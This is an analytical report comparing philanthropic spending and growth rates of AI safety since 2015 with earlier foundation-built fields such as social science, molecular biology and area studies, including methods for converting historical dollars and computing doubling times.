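# How fast AI safety has grown compared with fields that foundations built earlier

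## Four attempts to create a field, and how to compare them

Field-building is spending meant to increase the people, institutions and shared methods of a research area, rather than to buy a single result. American foundations have done this for more than a century. They helped to build social science from the 1920s, molecular biology from the 1930s, and area studies, which combines the languages, history, politics and economics of one region, from the 1940s. Since 2015 philanthropists have tried to do the same for AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The three older fields grew over decades, while AI safety has had about ten years, and some of its funders think it may not have many more before very capable AI arrives. Judging whether it has grown unusually fast requires measures that work for all four fields, and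 these need to be chosen carefully, especially those that involve money.

### What a field is, and what a patron can do about it

The Rockefeller Foundation's *How Do You Build a Field?* defines a field as a community of people and organisations who work on common problems, develop common theory or apply common practices. In practice, a field has researchers who see themselves as members, institutions that employ them, journals that publish their work, and courses that train their successors. American public health had little of this around 1909, when a Rockefeller commission began its campaign against hookworm, a parasitic disease of the rural South. The campaign's first staff were doctors who split their time between medical practice and public health. The foundation later paid for a school of public health at Johns Hopkins University, the first independent of a medical school, because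 it wanted graduates who would think of themselves as public health officers first.

Publication records can show roughly when a field forms. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, treated authors as points in a network and joint papers as the links between them. A new field's network starts as small, separate groups, which then join into a single cluster that holds most of the authors. The fields in the study approached this transition in the same mathematical way. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) repeated the test on more than 189,000 articles, sorted by topic into fields of many sizes, and found the same transition. The test is of little use for scholars who write alone or for policy staff who publish outside journals, and it doesn't explain why a field forms.

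*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005), a work of sociology, traces new fields to organised campaigns for intellectual change. It proposes that a campaign is more likely to arise when eminent scholars are unhappy with the prevailing work. The campaign is more likely to succeed if it has money and jobs to offer, has places where members can spend time with possible recruits, and presents its ideas in terms that matter to people already working in related fields. A patron can pay for the jobs and meeting places, but it can't make eminent scholars discontented and can help only a little with persuasion. The theory is a starting point drawn from case studies. When Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, asked who might put it to practical use, Frickel replied that the product was "still under development".

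Patrons have mostly funded new fields without a theory of how to build them. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, found that they pay for much the same things each time (workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres) and that these obvious methods often work. He studied bioethics most closely. The Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. None of the 94 American medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, the share had risen to 84 per cent. But the money came at a lucky time. According to a history by Baker that Muehlhauser quotes, American medical societies had declined to make authoritative statements on ethics, so courts and legislators looked elsewhere for experts. European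 medical societies kept that authority, and bioethicists there continued to play a secondary role.

To "create" a field here means only that a patron sets out to give a set of problems its own people, institutions and training where these are missing or scattered. The patron need not have had the idea, and the growth that follows may owe more to outside events than to grants. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Philanthropy as Field Builder* says that philanthropy can spark a field but needs governments and trained professionals to advance it. A field's growth figures therefore do not measure how much of the growth the patron caused.

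### The four cases

**Social science.** The Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial (the Memorial) spent its first years after 1918 on conventional charity. In 1922 it made Beardsley Ruml, a 27-year-old psychologist, its director. In a memorandum that September, Ruml argued that welfare work lacked tested general knowledge about human behaviour, and he proposed to develop the social sciences until they could supply it. University departments already existed, but a survey that Lawrence Frank made for the Memorial in 1923 found that they taught little about research methods, produced very few dissertations based on empirical work, and had no research fellowships, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's summary. The Memorial merged into the Rockefeller Foundation in 1929, and a new division there continued the programme.

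**Molecular biology.** Warren Weaver, a mathematician, joined the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 to direct its natural sciences division. From 1933 to 1951 he ran a programme to apply the tools of physics and chemistry to living things. Kohler points out in *The Management of Science* that geneticists and embryologists were already promoting this idea. He considers Weaver's role new, as a "manager of science" who chose the problems and then looked for scientists to work on them. The programme's name changed several times, and the Rockefeller Archive Center records that Weaver coined "molecular biology" only in 1938. A count of this field therefore has to follow the programme rather than the name.

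**Area studies.** The main patrons of this field were the Rockefeller Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Ford Foundation. In 1944 Rockefeller called a conference of its own officers, Carnegie representatives, university scholars and men with experience of wartime military training. Columbia University's Russian Institute followed in 1946 with Rockefeller support. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the aim was to deepen the understanding of foreign cultures and to train people whom the government could employ. Rockefeller and Carnegie concentrated on university centres, while Ford at first paid for fellowships and turned to institutions from 1960, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. *Rethinking the History of US Area Studies/Middle East Studies* draws on the foundations' archives to dispute historians' frequent description of area studies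 as a product of the Cold War. The early date of the conference fits that argument, and so does Rockefeller's funding of Chinese, Japanese and Russian teaching before the Second World War.

**AI safety.** Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, began making grants for AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall that there were not many obvious things to do. Open Philanthropy supported academic research, institutions that could study policy, and training for newcomers, and it deliberately funded people who disagreed with one another about the risks. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within 20 years. Berger and Oehlsen now write that society must build this field "on a deadline", whereas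 the older programmes had no comparable deadline.

A few AI safety groups are older than 2015. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published the interview with Frickel in July 2014. Muehlhauser, who conducted it, later moved to Open Philanthropy and wrote his study of early field growth with AI risk in mind. The comparison starts in 2015 for AI safety because a large patron arrived that year. The same rule sets the start of the other three cases, since economists, geneticists and teachers of Russian were all working before the foundations arrived. This makes percentage growth hard to compare, because AI safety started from a very small base, which produces high percentages. Social science started with whole university departments, so its percentage growth would be low even if the Memorial had added more people than AI safety gained.

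The choice of cases also biases the comparison. All three historical fields appear in the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Field-Building* collection, which means that they survived and that their patron is proud of them. Other Rockefeller efforts were less successful. Kohler describes a programme in "human biology" from the mid-1920s that did not survive the reorganisation of 1928, and a plan for earth science that the trustees dropped in 1934. The Memorial's venture into "parent education" was a short-lived fad. This report therefore compares AI safety's growth with that of successful fields, and a typical attempt at field-building has probably grown more slowly or disappeared.

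### Three measures and one formula

The comparison uses money per year, number of researchers, and founding rate, which is the number of new institutions per year.

Money per year means all spending on field-building, including fellowships, buildings and endowments. Counting only research grants would miss nearly all of the spending in the 1920s. Kohler reports that the International Education Board, another Rockefeller fund, gave only 1.6 per cent of its natural science funding directly to research from 1923 to 1929. The broad count makes timing less accurate, though, because foundations usually record appropriations, the sums that a board commits, and may pay them out over several later years. Endowments distort the timing even more, because they are recorded in one year but pay for salaries over decades. Averaging over several years reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

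The best unit for counting researchers is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year or the same amount shared among part-timers. A simple head count of the hookworm doctors would have suggested that public health was already a profession, when it still relied mostly on doctors working part-time. However, old sources rarely contain enough detail to count FTEs, and every count also depends on how the counter defines the field. In AI safety, one count may include only technical work on AI systems themselves, while another also includes non-technical work on policy, governance and advocacy.

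The founding rate is easier to establish because institutions leave dated records. But it doesn't account for closures or size, so a three-person office counts as much as a university centre.

To compare growth across fields of different sizes, it helps to restate an annual growth rate as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate. A quantity that grows by a fraction *r* each year is (1 + *r*) times as large after one year and (1 + *r*)^T times as large after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

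T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 10 per cent a year means a doubling time of 7.3 years. At 25 per cent it is 3.1 years, at 50 per cent 1.7, and at 100 per cent exactly one. The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works for slow growth but fails for young fields: at 50 per cent it gives 1.4 years, nearly a fifth too short.

Often only two counts of a field's size exist, some years apart. If a field has N₁ people at first and N₂ people *t* years later, its average doubling time is *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁). A hypothetical field that grows from 50 people to 800 in ten years has doubled four times, or once every two and a half years on average, which is growth of 32 per cent a year.

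The founding rate has to be treated separately because it is already a rate of change. If a field gains two institutions every year, its founding rate is constant, but its total takes longer to double as it grows. Going from two institutions to four takes one year, and going from 20 to 40 takes ten.

### Turning old dollars into new ones

A million dollars meant something different in 1925, and there is more than one defensible way to say how different.

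Price conversion restates an old sum in today's money by multiplying it by the current consumer price index and dividing by the index for the original year. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis publishes this formula and the US index back to 1913, including an average of 17.5 for 1925. The Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026) lists the same national index for recent years, with an average of about 322 for 2025. Dividing 322 by 17.5 gives 18.4, so $1 million in 1925 becomes $18.4 million in 2025 dollars.

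Output-share conversion restates an old sum as the amount that would be the same share of national output today. The calculation is the same as with the price index, but uses gross domestic product (GDP) instead. *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, gives the official yearly figures. Output was $74.2 billion in 1935 and $30,762 billion in 2025, according to the April 2026 update, so the multiplier for 1935 is 414.

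Converting 1925 dollars takes an extra step because the official series begins in 1929. An older series, FRED's *Gross National Product in Current Prices for United States* (2012), gives $88.5 billion for 1925 and $101.5 billion for 1929. The official 1929 figure is $104.6 billion, 3 per cent higher than the older one. Raising the 1925 estimate by the same 3 per cent gives $91.2 billion and a multiplier of 337, compared with 347 without the adjustment. *Historical Statistics of the United States* (2006) warns that the economists who made the early estimates were interested in long-run trends and did not intend their single-year figures to be precise. Even a 10 per cent error would barely change the gap between the two conversions.

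| Year of the original $1 million | Consumer price index | Value in 2025 by price conversion | US output | Value in 2025 by output-share conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 17.5 | $18.4 million | $91.2 billion (estimate) | $337 million |
| 1935 | 13.7 | $23.5 million | $74.2 billion | $414 million |
| 1955 | 26.8 | $12.0 million | $425.5 billion | $72 million |
| 2015 | 237.0 | $1.36 million | $18,295 billion | $1.68 million |

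Both multipliers are higher for 1935 than for 1925 because the Depression had lowered both prices and output. A dollar of Rockefeller money in the mid-1930s was therefore worth more than a dollar Ruml spent in the mid-1920s.

For 1925, the output-share multiplier is about 18 times the price multiplier, so the choice of method can reverse a comparison. Suppose one foundation spent $1 million on a field in 1925 and another spends $50 million on a different field in 2025. The modern foundation spends 2.7 times as much if we convert by prices, but the old one spent 6.7 times as much if we convert by share of output. The methods disagree in this way for any modern sum between $18.4 million and $337 million. For $1 million spent in 1955, the range is narrower, from $12 million to $72 million. For 2015 it almost disappears, so the choice of method hardly affects comparisons within AI safety's own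 decade.

Price conversion is right for measuring what a grant could buy in ordinary goods, such as a fellow's rent and food, and output-share conversion is right for measuring how large an effort the grant was for the country that made it. The cost of hiring researchers falls somewhere between the two, because salaries have risen with output per person, which has grown much faster than prices but more slowly than total output. The American population has roughly tripled since 1925, so dividing 337 by three suggests that $1 million in 1925 employed about as many people as $110 million would today. This figure is rough, but it implies that price conversion alone badly understates how many people the early foundations could hire.

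A third scale is the share of all research spending, which suits the question of how far a patron could shift what researchers worked on. The share depends heavily on which spending is included in the total. Before the Second World War, Kohler notes, American government and industry spent more on research than the foundations did, but they designed and carried out the work themselves. Foundations were the leading patrons of academic science, so a grant that was a small share of all research spending could be a large share of the money available to professors.

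AI safety raises the same difficulty in a different form, because the activity around it is growing so quickly. Berger and Oehlsen report that capital spending on AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 level, which means it doubled about every 2.7 years. The figure indicates only the scale of the industry, since data centres are not research. Still, a safety field whose budget doubled every three years over that period would have grown by 26 per cent a year, which is slower than data-centre spending grew.

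### Lining up the years

The natural way to compare the fields is to count years from each one's first large grant, since otherwise we would be comparing a young field with mature ones. Social science starts in 1923, when the Memorial began to support research centres at universities, and molecular biology in 1933. Area studies starts in 1946 with the Russian Institute, and AI safety in 2015. Year ten is then 1933, 1943, 1956 and 2025 respectively. Weaver's programme ran for 18 years, and AI safety will not reach that age until 2033.

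Counting by age has its own weakness, because it ignores what else was happening at the time. Social science reached year ten at the bottom of the Depression, which is also when molecular biology began. The Rockefeller Foundation's yearly return on the book value of its securities fell from about 6.6 per cent in 1929 to 4.2 per cent in 1933, Kohler reports, and the trustees did not want large new schemes. Slow growth in those years may reflect a shortage of money more than any belief that fields ought to grow slowly. After the war conditions favoured faster growth, and by the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale than the foundation had. New fields may also emerge in clusters. Frickel told Muehlhauser of early signs of this among the interdisciplinary social sciences in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, though he had not yet found a way to test the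 idea. Each series therefore needs calendar years as well as the field's age.

The starting year is uncertain by a year or two. Ruml took office in 1922, wrote his strategy between then and 1924, and awarded fellowships from 1924, so any of those three years is defensible. The choice matters little for growth measured over a decade, but a great deal over a short span. For example, a fourfold increase implies a doubling time of 18 months if it took three years, and two and a half years if it took five.

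## What foundations spent each year on social science, molecular biology and area studies

The usual accounts of the three older programmes give multi-year totals and often mix money promised with money paid. It is still possible to calculate an annual average for each programme, find the spending for a few single years, and in some cases separate spending on buildings from spending on research. In social science and molecular biology, the main funder seems to have reached its normal level of spending within a few years and then stayed near it. Spending on area studies rose steeply, mostly because a new funder with far more money began supporting the field.

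### Social science: the Memorial and its successor

The Rockefeller Archive Center says the Memorial appropriated about $40 million over its whole life and that over half, or at least $20 million, went to social science research. The trustees approved Ruml's programme in October 1922 and the merger in January 1929, a little over six years that touch eight calendar years. Dividing by seven is a fair compromise and gives at least $2.9 million a year, compared with $3.3 million for six years or $2.5 million for eight.

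The peak year is unclear. The Memorial distributed large sums as it closed, including more than $17 million for projects in memory of Laura Spelman Rockefeller and $10 million for a new fund that worked on public administration. A series of its total outlays would rise sharply at the end, mainly because the Memorial was shutting down.

It is also unclear how much of the $40 million the Memorial had paid out by then. The Archive Center describes the sum as appropriations, while Craver, in *Patronage and the Directions of Research in Economics*, writes that the Memorial had "spent" it by 1929. The difference matters because in the United States the Memorial mainly gave block grants, which usually ran for three to five years and left the recipient to divide the money. If the Memorial had promised the same amount every year from 1923 to 1928, with each grant paid in four equal yearly instalments,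 its annual payments would have matched its annual promises only from 1926, and the last instalment would have arrived in 1931. Researchers probably received the money later than the appropriations suggest, and continued to receive it for some time after the Memorial closed.

Six institutions received most of the Memorial's social science money. The University of Chicago got $3.4 million, the Brookings Institution in Washington $2.8 million, and the Social Science Research Council, which scholars had formed in 1923 to coordinate work across disciplines, $2.7 million. Columbia University received $1.4 million, the London School of Economics $1.25 million and Harvard $1.2 million. Together they received $12.75 million, which is 64 per cent of the total if the Memorial spent $20 million on social science and 51 per cent if it spent $25 million. Counting the council as one recipient may overstate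 the concentration a little, because it existed to support projects that crossed universities.

Ruml deliberately concentrated the money. Like other Rockefeller officers, he preferred institutions that were already strong, and he also wanted recipients who would do empirical work across disciplines and who wished to expand. Craver quotes an adviser who visited Cambridge in 1924, found its economists "not at all anxious to grow" and recommended giving Cambridge nothing, even though Keynes taught there. The Memorial funded the London School of Economics instead. From 1924 to 1928 the school received about $250,000 a year, which paid for buildings, a better library, research and full-time teachers, and added to a very small endowment.

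The Memorial's money cannot be divided cleanly into buildings and research. Chicago received $1.1 million for its Social Science Research Building, about a third of the university's $3.4 million total if that total includes the building. Another $725,000 went to the university's school for social workers. The Memorial also paid for child study institutes at half a dozen universities and for social work training elsewhere. Nearly all of this would count as field-building under a broad definition, though some of it would not be social science research in the strict sense.

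After the merger, Edmund Day, an economist and statistician, ran social science as a division of the Rockefeller Foundation. At first he kept making grants to institutions, although he preferred to fund specific projects in clearly defined fields. Craver reports that by 1930 more than a third of the foundation's social science appropriations went to research on economic instability. Some of Day's grants covered several years. In 1933, an economic research institute in Paris received $350,000 for seven years, or $50,000 a year, but a list of appropriations would put the whole sum under 1933. Day's staff also asked other donors to match large grants, and checked that local support would not fall as Rockefeller money came in. Where this worked, the institutions gained more than the foundation's figures show.

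The size of Day's budget has to be inferred. *1938* (2013), an unsigned online summary of the foundation's year, puts total appropriations at about $15.1 million, excluding administration. Medical sciences received $3.8 million and natural sciences $2.9 million. According to Kohler, the foundation had an unofficial policy of keeping its divisions roughly equal in size, so social science probably received roughly $3 million to $4 million in 1938, not far above the Memorial's average in the 1920s. This estimate is weak because it relies on one secondary source for the figures and on a policy that the officers may not have followed closely.

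### Molecular biology: a similar budget for a new purpose

Weaver inherited a large programme. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958*, he reports that three Rockefeller boards had appropriated $43.8 million for natural science before 1932: $12.2 million from the General Education Board, $15.6 million from the Rockefeller Foundation and $16.1 million from the International Education Board. Where the boards had specified a field, the physical sciences received nearly four times as much as biology.

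Weaver says that nearly 40 per cent of this money was broad in character and often went to buildings or general endowment, while Kohler says that almost all of the boards' science money went into buildings, equipment and endowments. Both can be right, because Weaver classified most grants by scientific field, including grants for construction. The International Education Board's largest items were $6 million for a telescope, nearly $3 million towards laboratories at Cambridge and $2 million for a biology building at Harvard. These three capital projects account for more than two thirds of its natural science money. Kohler's description is therefore the better guide to how much went directly into research.

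Kohler gives a more exact breakdown for 1929 to 1932, when the foundation spent $11.9 million on the natural sciences, or about $3 million a year. Of this, $7.98 million (67 per cent) was capital investment. The foundation spent $1.86 million on fellowships run by the National Research Council and $1.63 million on research, most of which universities could allocate as they chose. Grants for particular individuals' research came to only $368,000. Excluding capital investment, the foundation spent just under $1 million a year.

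When Weaver arrived in 1932, his division had roughly $2 million a year available. Rees, in *Warren Weaver*, considers this a large percentage of all the money then available for research in the United States. Weaver's first new grants were small by comparison. At the end of 1933, his division had five project grants in biology with budgets of $185,000, and the medical division had three with budgets of $154,900.

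Those grants show how much accounting rules can affect a yearly series. The trustees had suspended grants of more than one year, and Kohler notes that appropriations would otherwise have exceeded $1 million. The two budgets add up to $339,900, and three times that is $1.02 million, so it seems the officers would have made the same grants for three years instead of one. The scientists would have received the same amount in the first year, but the foundation would have recorded three times as much.

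In 1938 the natural sciences division appropriated $2.95 million, almost exactly its yearly average for 1929 to 1932. This is the highest documented figure for a single year, but an undocumented year may well have been higher, and 1940 is a likely candidate. *1940* (2013), a companion to the 1938 summary, reports that the division gave the University of California $1.15 million that year for a giant cyclotron, a machine that accelerates atomic particles. If appropriations did peak in 1940, much of the peak would have been due to this one piece of physics equipment, although *1940* describes the division's programme as "concerned almost entirely with experimental biology".

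Rees quotes Weaver's recollection that the programme he directed from 1932 to 1959 made roughly $90 million in grants. The annual report gives the exact sum as $88.3 million over 27 years, or $3.3 million a year. Only $48.9 million of that, or $1.8 million a year, supported experimental biology, so using the full total would nearly double the estimate of what the foundation spent on the new field. Most of the remaining $39.4 million went to agriculture, which the foundation began to support in the early 1940s and which has little to do with founding molecular biology.

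The $48.9 million still overstates spending on molecular biology. Nearly half, $23.4 million, was basic support for biology as a whole. Work that joined biology to physics received $3.3 million, and work that joined it to mathematics received $0.5 million. Subtracting these and the $11.1 million for the established branches of biology leaves $10.7 million for work that joined biology to chemistry. The three combinations with other sciences, which were closest to Weaver's original idea, received $14.4 million in total, or about $530,000 a year. That is a lower limit for molecular biology, because the $11.1 million for biology's own branches included genetics and some work that Weaver labelled molecular biology.

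Weaver warned against reading such categories too precisely. He had listed a grant to American mathematical journals as an exception to the programme, while a grant to the Royal Society for scientific journals counted as general support. The boundary between his programme and medicine was equally arbitrary. Over the same years the foundation appropriated more than $134 million for medical research, medical education and public health, much of which gave biologists knowledge, equipment and trained people. In 1937 it moved research on hormones, nutrition and sex biology from Weaver's division to the medical one, so part of any change in his budget around that year would have come from this transfer.

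Judging by the 27-year total of $48.9 million, the biology programme probably spent an average of between $1.8 million and $2.7 million a year from 1933 to 1951. The upper figure is the average if the entire total was spent in those 18 years. The lower figure is the average over all 27 years, and assumes that annual spending was no higher after 1951 than before. That assumption is reasonable, since Weaver reports that the foundation cut back parts of its biology programme in the United States once large sums became available from the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and other federal agencies.

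Weaver's main achievement was to redirect existing money to biology. From 1929 to 1932, biology had received $1.25 million, or about $310,000 a year. It later averaged $1.8 million a year, nearly six times as much, though the total budget for natural science was not clearly larger. If we also count the $3.1 million that went to marine biology and oceanography in those four years, biology's annual support grew by only about 65 per cent. But much of that $3.1 million must have paid for ships and buildings or for the study of the sea itself.

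### From endowments to project grants

The way the foundation gave money changed even more than the amount. From 1929 to 1932, it spent 67 per cent of its natural science money on capital. Over the 27 years of Weaver's programme, it spent 7.6 per cent on endowments and buildings, and 62.5 per cent on direct aid to scientists' research in universities and other laboratories. About 13.5 per cent went to training and 16.4 per cent to the foundation's own field operations in agriculture and virus research. The programme's percentages cover the full $88.3 million, not just biology, but the drop from 67 to 7.6 per cent is too large to be an effect of classification.

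The old method had a political advantage for the Rockefeller trustees, who, Kohler explains, feared accusations of dictating to scholars. Gifts to university endowments avoided such accusations because the universities decided how to use the income. Fellowships did too, because committees of the National Research Council chose the fellows.

By the middle of the 1920s, though, American universities had outgrown this kind of help. Kohler reports in *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* that eight private universities had endowments of between $20 million and $69 million. Legislatures gave the large state universities as much each year as an endowment of $100 million to $200 million would have earned. Raymond Fosdick, a Rockefeller trustee and adviser, wrote in 1927 that the boards' resources were now "relatively insignificant." A few million dollars of endowment could no longer change the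 direction of American higher education, but it could still make a difference in a small area of research.

Fosdick's reorganisation of the Rockefeller boards in 1928 made research the main purpose and allowed officers to support individuals for agreed pieces of work. The figures for 1929 to 1932 show that the natural sciences division nevertheless continued as before until Weaver arrived. Even Weaver at first hoped to rely on grants to institutions, along with fellowships and very small grants of $100 to $1,000 for former fellows.

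During the Depression, in 1933 and 1934, the foundation's income was falling just as payments on programmes from the 1920s were approaching their peak, so it suspended institutional grants and scattered small ones. That left the medium-sized project grant, which typically paid about $6,700 a year for three years, or $20,000 in all. $6,700 in 1935 is worth about $157,000 today. Trustees who disliked scattering money could accept a grant of this size, and it didn't look extravagant in a bad year. The universities covered the overheads. Project grants also let Weaver choose the work, which was often a collaboration between biologists and physical scientists on a new technique.

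By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects. At the typical rate they would have cost about $260,000 a year, a small part of the $2 million that had been available when he started. The rest of the budget had to cover fellowships and older commitments. Grants varied widely in size, and larger ones returned once the economy improved. Leopold Ruzicka, a chemist who studied sex hormones, received $58,800 in 1938 and another $150,000 in 1946, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline*.

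Scientists used up project grants within about three years, so these grants avoid most of the timing problem that endowments cause. Figures for Weaver's programme after 1934 are therefore a fairly good guide to what scientists had to spend each year. The figures for the 1920s are a poor guide because capital grants dominated then.

### Area studies: modest beginnings, then Ford

Rockefeller spent over $8 million on area studies from 1946 to 1954, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. That is about $900,000 a year. The programme lasted 12 years, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. The money paid for Columbia's Russian Institute and for Slavic, Far Eastern and Near Eastern studies at other American universities. Some of it also paid for work in Mexico City, Leiden, Stockholm and Tokyo, so spending in the United States was lower than the total. The total excludes what Rockefeller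 had spent on language teaching before and during the war, which gave the new centres textbooks, courses and teachers to start with.

Carnegie's grants included money for Russian studies at Harvard. The Archive Center doesn't say how much Carnegie gave, so $900,000 a year is a lower limit for the two foundations together. Even if Carnegie gave as much as Rockefeller, which is only a guess, the field would have received less than $2 million a year in its first decade, before Ford's contribution.

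Ford began offering fellowships for work on Asia and the Near East in 1952 and added Africa south of the Sahara in 1954. The Philanthropy Roundtable puts the fellowships at $35 million over 25 years, an average of $1.4 million a year. Ford's grants to institutions came to $15 million in 1960 and $21 million in 1961. Together, these grants were more than four times what Rockefeller had spent in nine years.

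*Education*, a news report in Time, describes a Ford grant of $15.1 million for the study of non-Western countries, which appears to be the $15 million grant of 1960. Harvard received $5.6 million, Columbia $5.5 million and the University of California $4 million. Ford chose the three universities that had already done the most in the field, much as Ruml had chosen Chicago and Columbia. Part of the money endowed professorships, because Ford wanted to make emergency programmes permanent. Weaver had given up endowment in the 1930s.

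We need to spread these grants over several years before comparing them with other spending. Early in 1965 Ford gave Harvard $12.5 million for international affairs, more than Rockefeller's entire area studies spending from 1946 to 1954. The Harvard Crimson reported that $5.5 million of it would pay for research over five years, which is $1.1 million a year. Harvard's previous large grant, from late 1959, also funded its research centres for five years. Ford's $36 million of grants from 1960 and 1961 comes to $7.2 million a year if we spread it over five years too. The endowed part would have paid out more slowly, so this figure is probably too high for any one year.

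Ford is often said to have spent about $270 million on international training and research between 1951 and 1966, but this figure is unverified. It would mean an average of $17 million a year, which is possible given the grants of the early 1960s. The fellowships and the grants of 1960 and 1961 add up to $71 million. Even if the larger total is right, it should not all be counted as spending on area studies, because the programme was much wider. The Ford Foundation's *1965 Annual Report* (1965) lists international legal studies, linguistics and general resources for international programmes under the same heading.

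The foundation figures exclude federal money, which should be listed separately. For area studies, they probably cover most of the new money in the years just after the war. They cover only part of the field's funding from 1959 onwards, because the National Defense Education Act of 1958 brought in federal money for language and area centres and for students who trained in them. Foundation figures also became a less complete measure of molecular biology's funding as that field grew and federal agencies took over.

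### The three fields on one scale

The table restates the main figures in 2025 dollars, using both conversions. Each figure is converted from the year in brackets, which for long averages is near the middle of the period.

| Programme | Dollars per year at the time | 2025 value by prices | 2025 value by output share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science: Memorial, average 1922–1929 (1925) | at least $2.9 million | $53 million | $963 million |
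| Molecular biology: experimental biology, average 1932–1958 (1945) | $1.8 million | $32 million | $245 million |
| Molecular biology: whole natural sciences division, highest documented year (1938) | $2.95 million | $67 million | $1,038 million |
| Area studies: Rockefeller, average 1946–1954 (1950) | $0.9 million | $12 million | $91 million |
| Area studies: Ford fellowships, average over 25 years (1964) | $1.4 million | $15 million | $63 million |
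| Area studies: Ford institutional grants, highest documented year (1961) | $21 million | $226 million | $1,149 million |
| Area studies: Ford institutional grants of 1960–1961, spread over five years (1961) | $7.2 million | $78 million | $394 million |

The area studies rows don't include spending by Carnegie or the federal government, and the social science rows don't include Day's division. The Memorial has no peak-year row because only its total is known.

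The ranking of the fields depends on whether we adjust spending for prices or measure it as a share of American output. Adjusted for prices, Ford's institutional grants were the largest, at $78 million a year even when spread over five years, compared with $53 million for the Memorial's programme. As a share of output, the Memorial's programme was more than twice as large as Ford's, because American output grew about sixfold between 1925 and 1961. Rockefeller's early area studies programme was small on both measures.

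The average for experimental biology doesn't show the decline over time. If Weaver had spent $1.8 million every year, that sum would have been worth $45 million in 1933 and $20 million in 1958 when converted by prices. Converted by share of output, it would have fallen from $973 million to $116 million, though the Depression somewhat inflates the 1933 figure. With a flat dollar budget, the foundation's share of American science shrank year after year, even before counting federal money.

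Growth within each programme was slow or hard to separate from a change of funder. The natural sciences budget grew from about $2 million in 1932 to $2.95 million in 1938, or 6.7 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in nearly 11 years. Much of this was recovery from the Depression, since the division had already averaged $3 million a year before Weaver came. In social science, the 1938 estimate is close to the 1920s average. The Memorial's own programme had grown from almost nothing to about $3 million a year after 1922, but it drew on a large existing endowment.

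Area studies grew fastest. Rockefeller gave an average of $0.9 million a year around 1950, and Ford gave about $8.6 million a year in the early 1960s, counting its fellowships and its institutional grants spread over several years. Spending therefore doubled about every three and a half years over 11 years. This estimate overstates growth by leaving out Carnegie's money at the start and understates it by leaving out federal money at the end. The rise came in steps, one from Ford's fellowships and a larger one from its institutional grants. The institutional grants came 14 years after Columbia's Russian Institute opened, when universities already had centres and some trained scholars to receive the money.

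## What has been spent each year on AI safety since 2015

Most funders of AI safety publish at least some of their grants online, but estimates of philanthropic spending in 2024 range from under $90 million to about $750 million, depending on what counts as AI safety and whether unpublished grants are included. A yearly series is still possible if each figure comes with a note on how it was made. On the narrower counts, spending grew quickly until about 2022, fell for two years, and has risen steeply since.

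### The first grants

The first large grants came from a $10 million programme that Elon Musk funded at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 research teams from almost 300 proposals. It planned to give them about $7 million over three years, according to *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this in August, or about 17 per cent, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. The other $5.8 million or so came from Musk, which made him the field's largest donor that year.

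AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar, was an early attempt to count all spending on AI safety. In 2014 two organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did almost all the work and together spent $1.75 million. Total spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety. These totals include an estimated $0.7 million in 2015 and $1.6 million in 2016 for researchers inside companies, at about $300,000 each.

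Farquhar tried to count money when people did the work, not when a donor announced the grant. He assumed that the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of their grants in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, they spent $2.6 million in 2016 and $2.2 million in 2017. A list of commitments would instead show $7 million in 2015 and nothing in 2016, a sharp drop that did not occur in the researchers' spending.

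An estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017 comes from the same post. It was a forecast made in February of that year, and Farquhar called it "a very loose guess". The post's breakdown by type of work adds up to $9.09 million, but its headline total is $10.5 million. Most of the gap is probably $1 million that Farquhar assumed for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, and added only to his charts. The forecast includes $2.1 million for company researchers and leaves out a research centre that Yoshua Bengio was planning and the institute's next round of grants.

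### Open Philanthropy becomes the main funder

A second widely used figure is $40 million for 2019. It comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which covers donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. AI received 10 per cent of the $416 million that these donors gave to all causes. The $40 million is an estimate based partly on average spending. The article averages Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because many of them cover three years or more. For other donors, it uses a guess of $30 million a year for long-term causes and the movement itself, and assigns part of that to AI. It describes all of these figures as extremely rough.

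The $40 million estimate for 2019 is more than four times the $9 million estimate for 2017, mostly because the method changed. The 2017 figure is a forecast of what researchers would spend, while the 2019 figure is an average of what donors committed over a period that includes 2017.

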